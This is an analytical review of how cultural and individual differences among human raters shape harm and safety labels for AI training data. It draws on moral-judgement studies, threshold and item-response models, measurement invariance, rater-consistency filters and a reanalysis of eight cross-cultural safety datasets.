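People can also judge the same act differently depending on how those involved are related. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which participants imagined someone treating them badly. In one scene, the participant does 80% of a job but the other person gives them only half of the pay. The researchers varied whether that person was a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. In the first study, 454 Chinese participants rated eight such scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 7 (very immoral).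 The average rating was 4.86 when the other person was a parent and 5.50 when the other person was a salesperson.

A later study compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants on 24 offences, including causing emotional harm without apologising and interrupting an important meeting. The Chinese participants were stricter than the Americans about superiors, colleagues and salespeople but less strict about parents, so a general tendency to judge harshly cannot explain the difference.

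The Americans were about 44 years old on average and the Chinese participants about 28, which weakens the comparison because age can affect moral judgements, as it does for polite lies. The paper also prints the same confidence interval for this study and the previous one, although one used a 7-point scale and the other a 100-point scale, so at least one of the intervals is probably wrong. The direction of the result still has some independent support. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* (Takamatsu, Park and Matsuo, 2024) cites an earlier study in which Chinese students, unlike American ones, judged strangers' illegal conduct harshly but forgave their parents' misconduct.

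Ding and colleagues measured how bad people thought an act was, so their results show how strictly people judge within each relationship. The theory behind their work, Relationship Regulation Theory, suggests that the relationship may also affect whether people count an act as wrong at all, because different kinds of relationship have different rules. Families share without keeping accounts, superiors and subordinates observe rank, equals take turns, and buyers and sellers expect returns in proportion to what they put in. If you do 80% of the work for half the pay, a business partner has underpaid you, but a family may just be sharing its income. On this view, a participant who is lenient towards a parent may think the division was fair, rather than forgiving an unfair one. Researchers could test this by asking participants whether the split was unfair before asking how bad it was.

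Takamatsu and colleagues argue that moral rules differ within East Asia because China, Japan and South Korea have developed different parts of their shared Confucian tradition. In their account, Chinese morality centres on duties to parents, which extend to friends, neighbours and colleagues. People in Japan distinguish sharply between a small circle of intimates and everyone else, and consider it morally unacceptable to inconvenience strangers in public. Koreans more readily extend family-like bonds to people outside the family. The article is theoretical and much of the evidence it cites comes from students, but its account fits the differences between *ijime*, *wang-ta* and *qifu*. A data collector who hired raters from all three countries as one "East Asian" group could average away these differences.

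### Grouping objects by kind or by relation

Some psychologists trace such findings to a more general difference in how people group things. In 1972 the psychologist Lian-Hwang Chiu compared 221 Chinese children in Taiwan with 316 American children, all in fourth or fifth grade. The children saw 28 sets of three pictures, chose the two in each set that went together, and explained why. Given a man, a woman and a child, for example, someone might pair the two adults because both are grown up, or the woman and the child because she looks after the child. The Chinese children gave more reasons based on relationships, and the American children gave more based on shared categories or features.

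Ji, Zhang and Nisbett did something similar with adults, using words such as "monkey", "panda" and "banana". The monkey can be paired with the panda, because both are animals, or with the banana, because monkeys eat bananas. Participants from mainland China and Taiwan answered differently in Chinese and English. Those from Hong Kong and Singapore, who generally learn English earlier, answered much the same way in both languages.

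Later research supports the method but complicates the contrast between countries, because responses also vary within China. Talhelm and colleagues (2014) gave a similar task to Han Chinese students and found that those from rice-growing provinces chose more relational pairs than those from wheat-growing provinces. They suggest that rice farming encourages people to think in terms of relationships because it requires neighbours to cooperate on irrigation.

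Related findings have only partly replicated. *United States–China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* (Cao, Carstensen and colleagues, 2024) repeated 12 tests that had previously shown a difference between the two countries. Five again showed clear differences, five showed none, and two showed small differences in the opposite direction. A person's score on one task also had little relation to their score on another, so there is little reason to think that a single "relational" style of thinking explains all the differences.

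It is risky to apply results from the monkey, panda and banana task to judgements of harm. People who pair the monkey with the banana still know that the panda is an animal. They prefer one of two sensible pairings, so the task shows which connection seems more important to them, not where they would draw the boundary of "animal". A rater who has to decide whether a reply is harmful faces a different question, which also involves victims, intentions and blame. The pairing task involves none of these.

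The object studies suggest the hypothesis that raters who pay more attention to relationships will change their verdict more when a prompt reveals who is related to whom. Ding and colleagues' results are consistent with this hypothesis, but their participants did not do a grouping task. Studies in which people from different countries rate the same harmful texts provide much more direct evidence about how people label harm.

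### Several versions of a concept in one country

All these comparisons treat a country, or at least a group within it, as having one way of sorting things. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested how far people in one country share even ordinary concepts. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one word, either an animal such as "finch" or a politician's name. Participants answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" for 36 pairs. They saw every pair twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

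People gave the same answer on both occasions 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. But Marti and colleagues report that two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time on average.

That figure is hard to interpret. When a question has only two possible answers, about half of all pairs of people will agree even if opinion is evenly split, and more will agree if it isn't. Yet the researchers' averages for individual words go as low as 33%, so they probably calculated something other than simple agreement. Their estimate of how many versions of each concept exist doesn't depend on this number. It comes from a statistical method that groups people by their answers:

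1. The method turns each participant's answers about a word into a list of 36 choices. People with similar lists may share a version of the concept.
2. It does not fix the number of versions in advance. It begins with a mild preference for few, large groups: before it considers the answers, the chance that a person joins an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and the chance of starting a new group is the same as that of joining a group of one.
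3. It then considers how well each possible grouping explains the answers. Members of a group don't have to answer identically. The researchers set the tolerance so that two members would agree about 88% of the time, as often as people agreed with themselves.
4. A computer starts with everyone in one group and reassigns people one at a time, over hundreds of rounds. Groupings that balance simplicity and fit come up most often, and their frequency shows how likely each number of groups is.
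5. Finally, the researchers estimate how many versions their sample missed. They borrow a formula from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen only once or a few times to estimate how many they haven't seen at all.

With around 90 people per word, the method found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. A second experiment with 1,000 people used yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and found similar numbers of versions. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

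The conclusion that there are several versions is more certain than their exact number. The method will divide people into groups even if their opinions vary continuously. Participants also repeated their answers within a single session, when they might have remembered their earlier ones. If they would have changed more answers a week later, the method should have allowed more differences within each group and would probably have found fewer groups. Some people may also know little about finches, which is a difference in knowledge as well as in the concept.

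Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who assumes a country has one category system. Suppose there are two versions of "harmful", and 70% of people in one country hold the first while 70% in another hold the second. Two people from the same country will share a version 58% of the time, and two from different countries 42% of the time. The countries differ, but knowing a rater's country only modestly improves a guess about which version they hold. Hiring one rater from each country could easily produce two people with the same version, or two who disagree in the opposite direction from their countries.

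In Gelfand's survey, the average scores for how tight each nation's norms were were highly reliable, but nationality accounted for only about 13% of the variation in individual answers. The questions were about a country's norms in general, so the share could be larger or smaller for particular words. Marti and colleagues studied only people in the United States, so their results cannot show whether differences between countries are larger than the ones they found within one. They also asked only about animals and politicians, so we don't know how many versions of "harmful" or "lie" people have.

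The study's participants were poor judges of how common their own answers were. On most questions, they expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their estimates clearly rose only when actual agreement was higher than that. This makes it doubtful that raters can correct for their own version of a concept by imagining what others would think. OpenAI's toxicity scale required raters to make this kind of guess, because its middle score included text that "some people" could consider toxic.

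## How a category difference becomes a label

The form of a question affects how much a difference in category boundaries changes the label. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used a four-point scale for whether a comment was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) used a five-point scale for harm: "not harmful", "likely not harmful", "ambiguous", "likely harmful" and "clearly harmful". The points on the second scale describe how certain the rater is. A rater who is sure a post does slight harm should choose the top point, but one who assumes the scale measures severity would choose a lower one.

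### From reading to rating

A rater answers such a question in roughly four steps. The rater notices features of the reply, decides whether the word applies, judges how strongly it applies, and chooses a point on the scale. The steps probably overlap in practice, but separating them shows where two raters can differ.

Statisticians often describe this process with a threshold model, in which a person forms an impression of a certain strength and gives a higher answer each time the strength passes another threshold. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, applies one to survey answers from different countries. A simplified version for the question "How disrespectful is this reply?", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), needs these quantities:

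- x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two features that the rater sees in the reply, here rough language and contradicting an elder.
- r₁ and r₂ are how much each feature counts towards "disrespectful" for this rater.
- e is random variation, such as a lapse of attention.
- s is the strength of the rater's impression: s = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + e.
- b is the point at which the word begins to apply. The rater considers the reply disrespectful if s is greater than b.
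- c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ are how far beyond b the impression must go before the rater gives at least a 1, 2, 3 or 4.

The thresholds are b + c₁, b + c₂, b + c₃ and b + c₄, and the label is the number of thresholds that s exceeds.

In this model, the r values and b together define the category boundary. The r values describe the rater's prototype of disrespect, and b sets how far a case can be from that prototype and still count. The c values describe how the rater uses the scale. Because b and c appear only added together, ratings for one word cannot show whether a rater has a narrow idea of "disrespectful" or rarely gives high numbers. Ratings for other words can help, because a habit of giving low numbers should also affect answers about "harmful" or "dishonest".

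Suppose a user's grandfather has told the family that a train journey takes two hours, when it takes three. The user asks for a message to the family chat. Reply A tells him rather bluntly that he is wrong, which counts as one unit of rough language and two of contradicting an elder. Reply B complains about the "bloody train" and gives the right time without mentioning his mistake, which counts as two units of rough language and none of contradiction. Three raters score both replies, with b at 0.5 and no random variation.

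| Rater | r₁ and r₂ | Thresholds | Label for A | Label for B | More respectful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 1 and 0 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Kim | 1 and 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Robin | 1 and 1 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 3 | 2 | B |

Kim has the same impressions as Alex but rates every reply one point higher, so the ranking stays the same. Robin uses the scale as Alex does but counts contradicting an elder as disrespectful, which reverses the ranking.

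### What a choice between two replies removes

If the question is which of two replies is more disrespectful, the rater compares their values of s and needs no thresholds. Alex and Kim then give identical answers, and Robin still disagrees with both. Asking for a comparison therefore removes a constant shift in scale use, but not a difference in what the word covers. It also lets Kim distinguish impressions of strength 3 and 4, which would both get a 4, the top of the scale, if Kim rated them separately.

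b does not affect this comparison either, so two raters who differ only in how broadly they apply the word will agree. But raters of model replies usually choose the better reply overall, and then b can matter again. In the earlier dinner invitation example, suppose two raters find the polite excuse equally untrue and both reject any reply they class as a lie. If the excuse falls just inside one rater's boundary for a lie and just outside the other's, the first will prefer a blunt refusal and the second may prefer the excuse.

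Many preference datasets also record how much better one reply is, as HelpSteer3-Preference did with its scale from −3 to 3. How annotators use the scale then affects the size of the label, though usually not which reply it favors. People's choices and ratings can also disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues cite older experiments in which people chose one option but gave the rejected one a higher score.

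Researchers can fit a threshold model to real labels. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use about 50,000 social media comments that some 11,000 people rated on ten questions about hate speech. For each step up a question's scale, their model is:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater gives answer k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the answer one step lower. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect. α is the rater's "severity", which in this model means reluctance to give a high rating, and τₖ is the threshold for that step.

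Kim's habit fits into α because it is the same for every comment, but Robin's depends on what the comment contains, so the model needs an extra term for that combination of rater and content. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, added such terms in an analysis of the same collection of comments. At the same estimated level of hatefulness, raters were more likely to find elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group, a pattern that a single severity score for each rater would have hidden.

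The same limit applies to models of culture. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) adds one constant to its main model for each cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers on the World Values Survey. These constants can show that one zone's safety ratings are higher than another's, but not, by themselves, whether the zones draw the category boundary differently or use the rating scale differently.

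### Whether a question works the same way in every group

Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots existed. Measurement invariance requires that people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. When the chances differ, the question (or "item") shows differential item functioning (DIF). Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that a difference in average answers is not enough to show DIF, because the groups may really differ in the trait. The gap between the groups' chances can be the same at every level of the trait (uniform DIF) or change with the level (non-uniform DIF).

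Researchers usually test invariance with several questions about one trait, and distinguish three levels, each stricter than the last:

- The same structure: the same questions belong together in every group. If answers about "rude" and "contradicts an elder" rise and fall together in one country but not in another, the questions do not measure the same thing in both.
- The same loadings: a loading is how strongly an answer rises with the trait. With equal loadings, researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things in each group.
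- The same thresholds: people at the same level of the trait also switch from one answer to the next at the same point. Comparisons of average ratings between groups depend on this level.

In the model of the three raters, Kim fails at the third level. Robin fails earlier, because a different set of features makes up the trait.

These tests need what psychologists call an anchor, a question that works the same way in both groups. Wallin and Huang use an invented example to show what happens if the anchor is wrong. Two groups have the same average level of a trait and answer five questions. At equal levels of the trait, the groups respond identically to the first three questions, but one group agrees more readily with the last two. An analyst wrongly assumes the fifth question is neutral and uses it as the anchor. The table shows, in log odds, how much more readily that group agrees with each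 question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Group difference in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Analyst's estimate | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The analyst wrongly concludes that the trait differs and blames the three questions that worked. Both rows predict exactly the same answers, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

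The problem is worse when people answer only one question. In Padgett's model, people in Indonesia appear to give higher answers to a question about happiness than people elsewhere. Padgett acknowledges that they may be happier or may tend to answer higher. Answers in India distinguished less sharply between happy and unhappy people, but opinions there may vary more. Padgett's method for single questions compensates for the missing information by penalising differences between countries, and he recommends using several questions whenever possible. A preference dataset has the same weakness if it records only which reply people think is better.

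Rating tasks add a difficulty that psychological tests such as happiness surveys do not have, because the trait being measured belongs to the reply rather than to the person answering. The analyst has to compare groups on replies that are "equally disrespectful", but can estimate disrespectfulness only from the raters, who may disagree about what the word means. If most raters share Alex's version of the meaning, the model's scale will reflect it, and Robin's version will appear as a departure. Anchoring vignettes, short invented cases that every rater judges, can help with differences in how raters use the scale, as the section on designing questions explains.

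### Extreme and agreeing answers

In survey research, people with an extreme response style tend to favour the ends of a scale, and people with an acquiescent style tend to agree or give high answers whatever the question. Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, measured both styles in 361 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy. The participants listened to music that an AI model had generated to suggest a sweet, sour, bitter or salty taste, then rated the clips from 1 to 5 on twelve descriptions (the four tastes, six emotions, "hot" and "cold").

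Japanese participants gave an average rating of 2.69, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. But only 26% of their ratings were at either end of the scale, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy. The high average probably reflects a tendency to agree, at least partly, because Japanese participants rated both positive and negative emotions higher.

To remove these habits, Spanio and colleagues subtracted each participant's average from their ratings and divided the result by the participant's spread. The overall difference between countries, which had been the largest effect in the data, disappeared. But the countries still differed about as much in which descriptions people matched to which music. Participants in Italy and Japan mostly described rough, dissonant clips as sour, while those in Argentina mostly described them as bitter. Kim and Robin differ in the same way,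 though the music example doesn't involve moral judgment.

Spanio and colleagues conclude that most of the overall difference came from scale use. Their method cannot quite establish that, because giving everyone the same average removes real differences in level along with habits of scale use. If Japanese listeners had heard more of every taste and emotion, that difference would have disappeared too. The pattern that remained is better evidence, but it also has more than one possible explanation. People answered in their own languages, so the words for "sour" and "bitter" may differ in meaning. Listeners within each country agreed only weakly, and the Argentine participants were about 15 years older on average than the Japanese ones.

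The twelve descriptions also grouped differently across countries. In Argentina, ratings of "salty", "sweet" and "happy" rose and fell together, while in Italy "sweet" was nearly in a group of its own. The three pairs of countries scored between 0.46 and 0.78 on a measure of similarity for which researchers usually require 0.95 to call two structures equivalent. The questions therefore seem to have failed the first level of invariance, although the researchers treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

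Fixed examples can reduce differences in scale use. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100, ratings nearly everyone can agree on. But they told raters to place everything in between according to their own values, and they had chosen mostly borderline prompts.

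### What consistency checks can detect

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether labels express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real view. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the task, such as a confusing or misunderstood question. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if the view is not fully settled.

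The researchers looked for these in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored replies in their own conversations with chatbots. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person had given identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, so the researchers classed this as a constructed preference. They sorted the cases by judgement, and other people might have sorted some differently.

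PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared similar ones. On three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the score differences were larger than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

For a broader measure, the researchers used AI models to sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or harm to children. They calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, then divided this by how much that rater's scores varied within random groups of prompts of the same size. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes little difference. Because the comparison uses only the rater's own scores, a tendency to give extreme scores does not make someone look inconsistent.

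Based on details in the paper's appendix, filtering out the less consistent raters appears to change the majority verdict on harm for about 11% of prompts and raise the average harm rating by about 6.6 points out of 100. The paper's main result gives larger figures, 18.6% and 13.2 points. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with using everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these together, but only the first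 17 would result from removing the less consistent raters.

That is still a substantial effect, but its cause is uncertain. A rater who generally gives lower scores will put more borderline prompts below 50, whether they have a narrower idea of harm or are reluctant to use high numbers. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, and Li and colleagues deliberately generated them at many levels. A careful rater who responds to those differences could have a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt about children a 90.

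Consistency checks also miss a rater who consistently uses a different meaning, such as the one who always reads "helpful" as "informative". In the threshold model, repeating a question shows whether e is large, but not whether the r values match anyone else's. Robin would give the two messages a 3 and a 2 every time. To detect such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend DIF analysis, comparisons of how answers group together in different populations, and interviews with raters. They propose using these methods across cultures but did not do so themselves.

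High agreement does not guarantee that a question's answers form a correctly ordered scale. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer the hate-speech questions, the models agreed well on the question about violence, yet the thresholds for its five answers were in the wrong order. The dataset's creators had already reduced the genocide question from five answers to two because human raters had a similar problem with it.

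### Whether filtering could remove one culture's raters

No one seems to have published a test of whether consistency filters remove raters from one culture more than another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, age, education, politics and several other traits barely predicted how inconsistent a PluriHarms rater was. But all the raters were in the United States, and the analysis included no measure of culture.

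The ratio counts scores as consistent if they follow the researchers' themes, which gives some reason for concern. Some raters might judge the harm of a request mainly by how the people involved are related. Their scores would vary widely within a theme such as privacy, so they could look inconsistent even if they applied their own rule consistently. If that rule were more common in one country, the filter would remove more of that country's raters.

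Other filters could more directly remove raters who consistently apply a different boundary. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers' intentions, treated choosing the same answer overwhelmingly often as a sign of low engagement and excluded raters who did so. That is a reasonable guess about shopping, but in a task about harm, someone with a very narrow idea of harm would also choose "not harmful" nearly every time. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a check in which native speakers of each language had to label "inappropriate" more than 95% of certain samples that an earlier stage had already judged inappropriate. A group with a different boundary could fail this check even if it worked carefully. The project also replaced samples on which two raters' answers could not be reconciled, and those may be the ones where boundaries differ most.

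There is better evidence that attention checks remove a larger share of participants in some countries than in others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in several countries about AI regulation. About 61% of respondents passed a demanding check, and the rate varied by country. Excluding everyone who failed did not substantially change the results, so unequal removal does not always distort the findings. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) recruited fewer people in Japan than in the United States, partly because the researchers expected to exclude fewer Japanese participants. No Japanese participant failed the attention check.

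Passing such a check is also weak evidence of careful work. According to *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026), people's results on four checks in one survey were only modestly related. Inattentive people can pass by luck, and attentive people can fail by misreading. Those who pass may therefore not represent attentive people in general, which can bias results in either direction. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the checks leave young and less educated people under-represented. A country whose raters are mostly young could therefore lose more of them for reasons largely unrelated to culture.

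Some data collectors already check quality in ways that could expose the problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large preference dataset, reports the removal of more than 350 raters who had failed several quality checks. The team assessed quality both for individuals and for groups of 500 raters who shared a country and language, and asked raters to explain some of their choices in writing. A reason such as "you shouldn't correct your grandfather in front of everyone" would show that an unexpected choice was not careless.

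A direct test would need a crossed design, in which raters from every country judge the same items. Researchers could apply the usual filters, count how many raters each country loses, and compare the countries' labels before and after. If the filters remove mostly random answers, differences between countries on borderline items should remain or become clearer. If the differences shrink, researchers could use repeated items to help determine whether the excluded raters had been careless or had consistently applied a different boundary.

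## How much culture shows in existing ratings

Published collections of safety ratings could show how far labels differ between cultures, but few record enough about the raters. Saakyan and colleagues followed the citations of well-known safety datasets and searched the papers of major AI conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety". They found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight were datasets that reported both the raters' demographics, such as age and gender, and their countries. Most of what we know about culture in safety ratings therefore comes from these eight datasets, and no two of them used quite the same design. Many of the other records probably contained no ratings, so the search doesn't show how many safety datasets left out raters' countries.

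| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Crossed by country? | Variance between raters that culture explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | Not by design | None |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | No | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | No | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | Yes | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | Not by design | 2.1% (could be chance) |
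| D3CODE | Offensive comments | 4,309 | Yes | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | Yes | 1.1% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,416 | Yes | 3.2% |

The last column comes from Saakyan and colleagues' own analysis, which adjusts for the raters' age and gender, and for their ethnicity in all but the two datasets that did not record it.

### The model

Saakyan and colleagues assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries along two axes according to their answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and having a say in decisions. Zones also reflect history and religion, and countries in the same zone can be far apart. For example,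 the Philippines is in the Latin American zone.

For ratings on a graded scale, the model with both culture and demographics is, in simplified notation:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + Cᵢ + Eᵢ + Aᵢ + Gᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- Hᵢⱼ is the rating that rater i gives to item j, with higher numbers for more harmful.
- β₀ is the average rating for a chosen reference group, such as young men in English-speaking countries.
- Cᵢ is the amount that the rater's cultural zone adds or subtracts.
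- Eᵢ, Aᵢ and Gᵢ do the same for ethnicity, age group and gender.
- uᵢ is the rater's personal tendency to rate higher or lower than others in the same groups.
- vⱼ is how harmful the item seems to raters in general.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever remains, including lapses of attention and this rater's particular reaction to this item.

The model treats uᵢ, vⱼ and εᵢⱼ as random draws from bell curves and estimates how widely each varies. It is called multilevel because it accounts for ratings being grouped by rater and by item. Without uᵢ, the model would count 40 ratings from one strict Egyptian as 40 independent pieces of evidence about Egypt.

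To test whether culture matters, the researchers fitted the model with and without Cᵢ. Adding Cᵢ improved the fit by more than chance would in six of the eight datasets, including all four crossed ones. This is reassuring because the groups in the crossed datasets judged the same material.

The two exceptions have fairly ordinary explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters came from one zone. In DIVE, a rater's zone predicted ratings by itself but did not improve the prediction once the model included demographics, perhaps because ethnicity and country of birth overlap so much.

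### A clear effect that explains little

Adding cultural zone to the model reduced the variance between raters by about 5% on average, whether or not the model already included demographics. Much of that average comes from CulturalFrames, where each country's raters judged a different set of images, so differences between the images could be mistaken for differences between the raters. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is about 2.7% when the model already includes demographics.

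In D3CODE, the differences between cultural zones are nearly certain but small. Raters scored comments from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). Compared with raters in English-speaking countries, those in the African-Islamic zone scored the comments 0.30 points higher on average, and those in the Confucian zone 0.19 points lower. The gap between these two zones, the widest in the data, is about half a point. But within a zone, raters' personal tendencies to score high or low have a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. The tendencies of two people picked at random from the same zone would therefore differ by about 0.7 points on average, more than the gap between the two zones.

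With over 4,000 raters and 139,000 ratings, each zone's average is precise enough to make a half-point gap between zones unmistakable. But the gap is little help in predicting how any one person will rate. Similarly, a large survey can easily detect a small difference in average height between two countries, even though knowing someone's nationality barely helps you guess their height.

The 5% is also a percentage of only the variation in uᵢ, which makes up about 22% of all the variation in D3CODE's ratings, so cultural zone explains roughly 1% of the total. Another 56% is in εᵢⱼ. Suppose raters in one zone object to blasphemy and raters in another object to insults about nationality, but both zones give the same average rating. Cᵢ would be the same for both zones, and their disagreement would go into εᵢⱼ along with the careless answers. The 5% therefore measures how well culture predicts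 a rater's general level, and does not limit how much cultures may differ over which items are offensive.

Culture can also change how other rater characteristics, such as gender, relate to ratings. In D3CODE, women rated comments 0.26 points higher than men did in English-speaking countries but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. Saakyan and colleagues found convincing evidence of such combined effects only in this dataset, which is the largest they studied and the only one to balance age and gender within each zone.

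### Items that only one group calls unsafe

Averages can hide items on which one part of the world disagrees with the rest. To look for these, Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters by cultural quadrant (the map's axes divide it into four), because this left more raters per item in each group. They call an item culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. A dataset without raters from that quadrant would record the item as safe.

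The test works as follows:

1. For each quadrant, count the ratings (n) and how many of them say "unsafe" (k). On graded scales, anything above the lowest answer usually counts as unsafe. A quadrant needs at least three ratings, which cannot all come from one gender or age group (or, in some datasets, one ethnicity).
2. Estimate what share of people in the quadrant would say "unsafe". Before the count, every share from 0 to 100% is treated as equally likely. After it, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution.
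3. Calculate H, the probability that this share is more than half.
4. Multiply one quadrant's H by (1 − H) for each of the others. The result, S, is the probability that this quadrant alone has an "unsafe" majority.
5. Flag the item if S is above 0.5 for one of the quadrants.

Two people's answers can be enough to flag an item. If two out of three raters in one quadrant say "unsafe", the distribution is Beta(3, 2) and H is 11/16, or 0.69. If none of the three raters in each of the other three quadrants says so, each of those quadrants has the distribution Beta(1, 4) and an H of 1/16. Then S = 11/16 × (15/16)³ = 0.57, which is high enough for the item to be flagged.

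Accidents of this kind would be fairly common. If culture made no difference and every rater had the same 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, chance alone would flag about 5% of the items with three raters in each of four quadrants.

Many quadrants had more than three raters, and some flagged items look like real disagreements. One comment complained about how long the Roman Catholic Church was taking to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant considered it harmful, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. But more raters don't entirely solve the problem, because the test depends only on which side of 50% each quadrant falls. If 52% of one quadrant and 48% of another would call an item unsafe, it counts as culturally sensitive even though the two hardly differ.

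The test flagged an average of 10.5% of items in the six datasets that Saakyan and colleagues could analyze, and between 10.9% and 13.9% in the four larger ones. Requiring S to be above 0.7 lowered the average to 3.4%. Two votes out of three in a quadrant can never meet this stricter threshold, because S cannot exceed that quadrant's own value of 0.69. In the example without cultural differences, chance would flag only about 0.4% of items at this threshold.

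So about two-thirds of the items behind the 10% figure have a score between 0.5 and 0.7. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, each of these has a 30% to 50% chance of not fitting the description. Some unflagged items will fit it, so the true share could be lower or higher than 10%. The test probably flags too many items, because it assumes the quadrants' opinions are unrelated before the votes come in. If three quadrants consider an item safe, the fourth probably does too, so an exception should need stronger evidence. The 10% is more useful as an estimate of how many items deserve extra ratings than as a count of cultural disagreements.

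The 10% is a percentage of all items with usable ratings, including safe ones, although Saakyan and colleagues describe it in their conclusion as the share of unsafe items that a dataset could miss. A dataset that left out one quadrant would miss only some of the flagged items. In D3CODE, it would miss 289 of them (6.5% of the items tested) without the traditional, survival quadrant, and 12 (0.3%) without the secular, survival quadrant.

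### Earlier studies with the same texts in every country

The original studies of the crossed datasets contain details that the common model in this reanalysis leaves out. For *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), people in 21 countries and eight regions rated 4,554 English comments, with at least three raters per region for each comment. The comments were chosen to be contentious. Half were mostly ones that had divided earlier raters. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and these drew the most disagreement between regions. A more ordinary set of comments would probably have shown less disagreement.

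An earlier paper on the same ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), reports average scores from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese-influenced region of East and Southeast Asia to 1.19 in the Arab region. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. But individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. The individual share is smaller in Saakyan and colleagues' model of the same data, but in both analyses individual differences explain far more of the variance than culture does.

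Raters also completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), statistically explained part of the difference between regions. Raters who scored one point above their country's average on care gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher. The increase for purity was 0.05 points.

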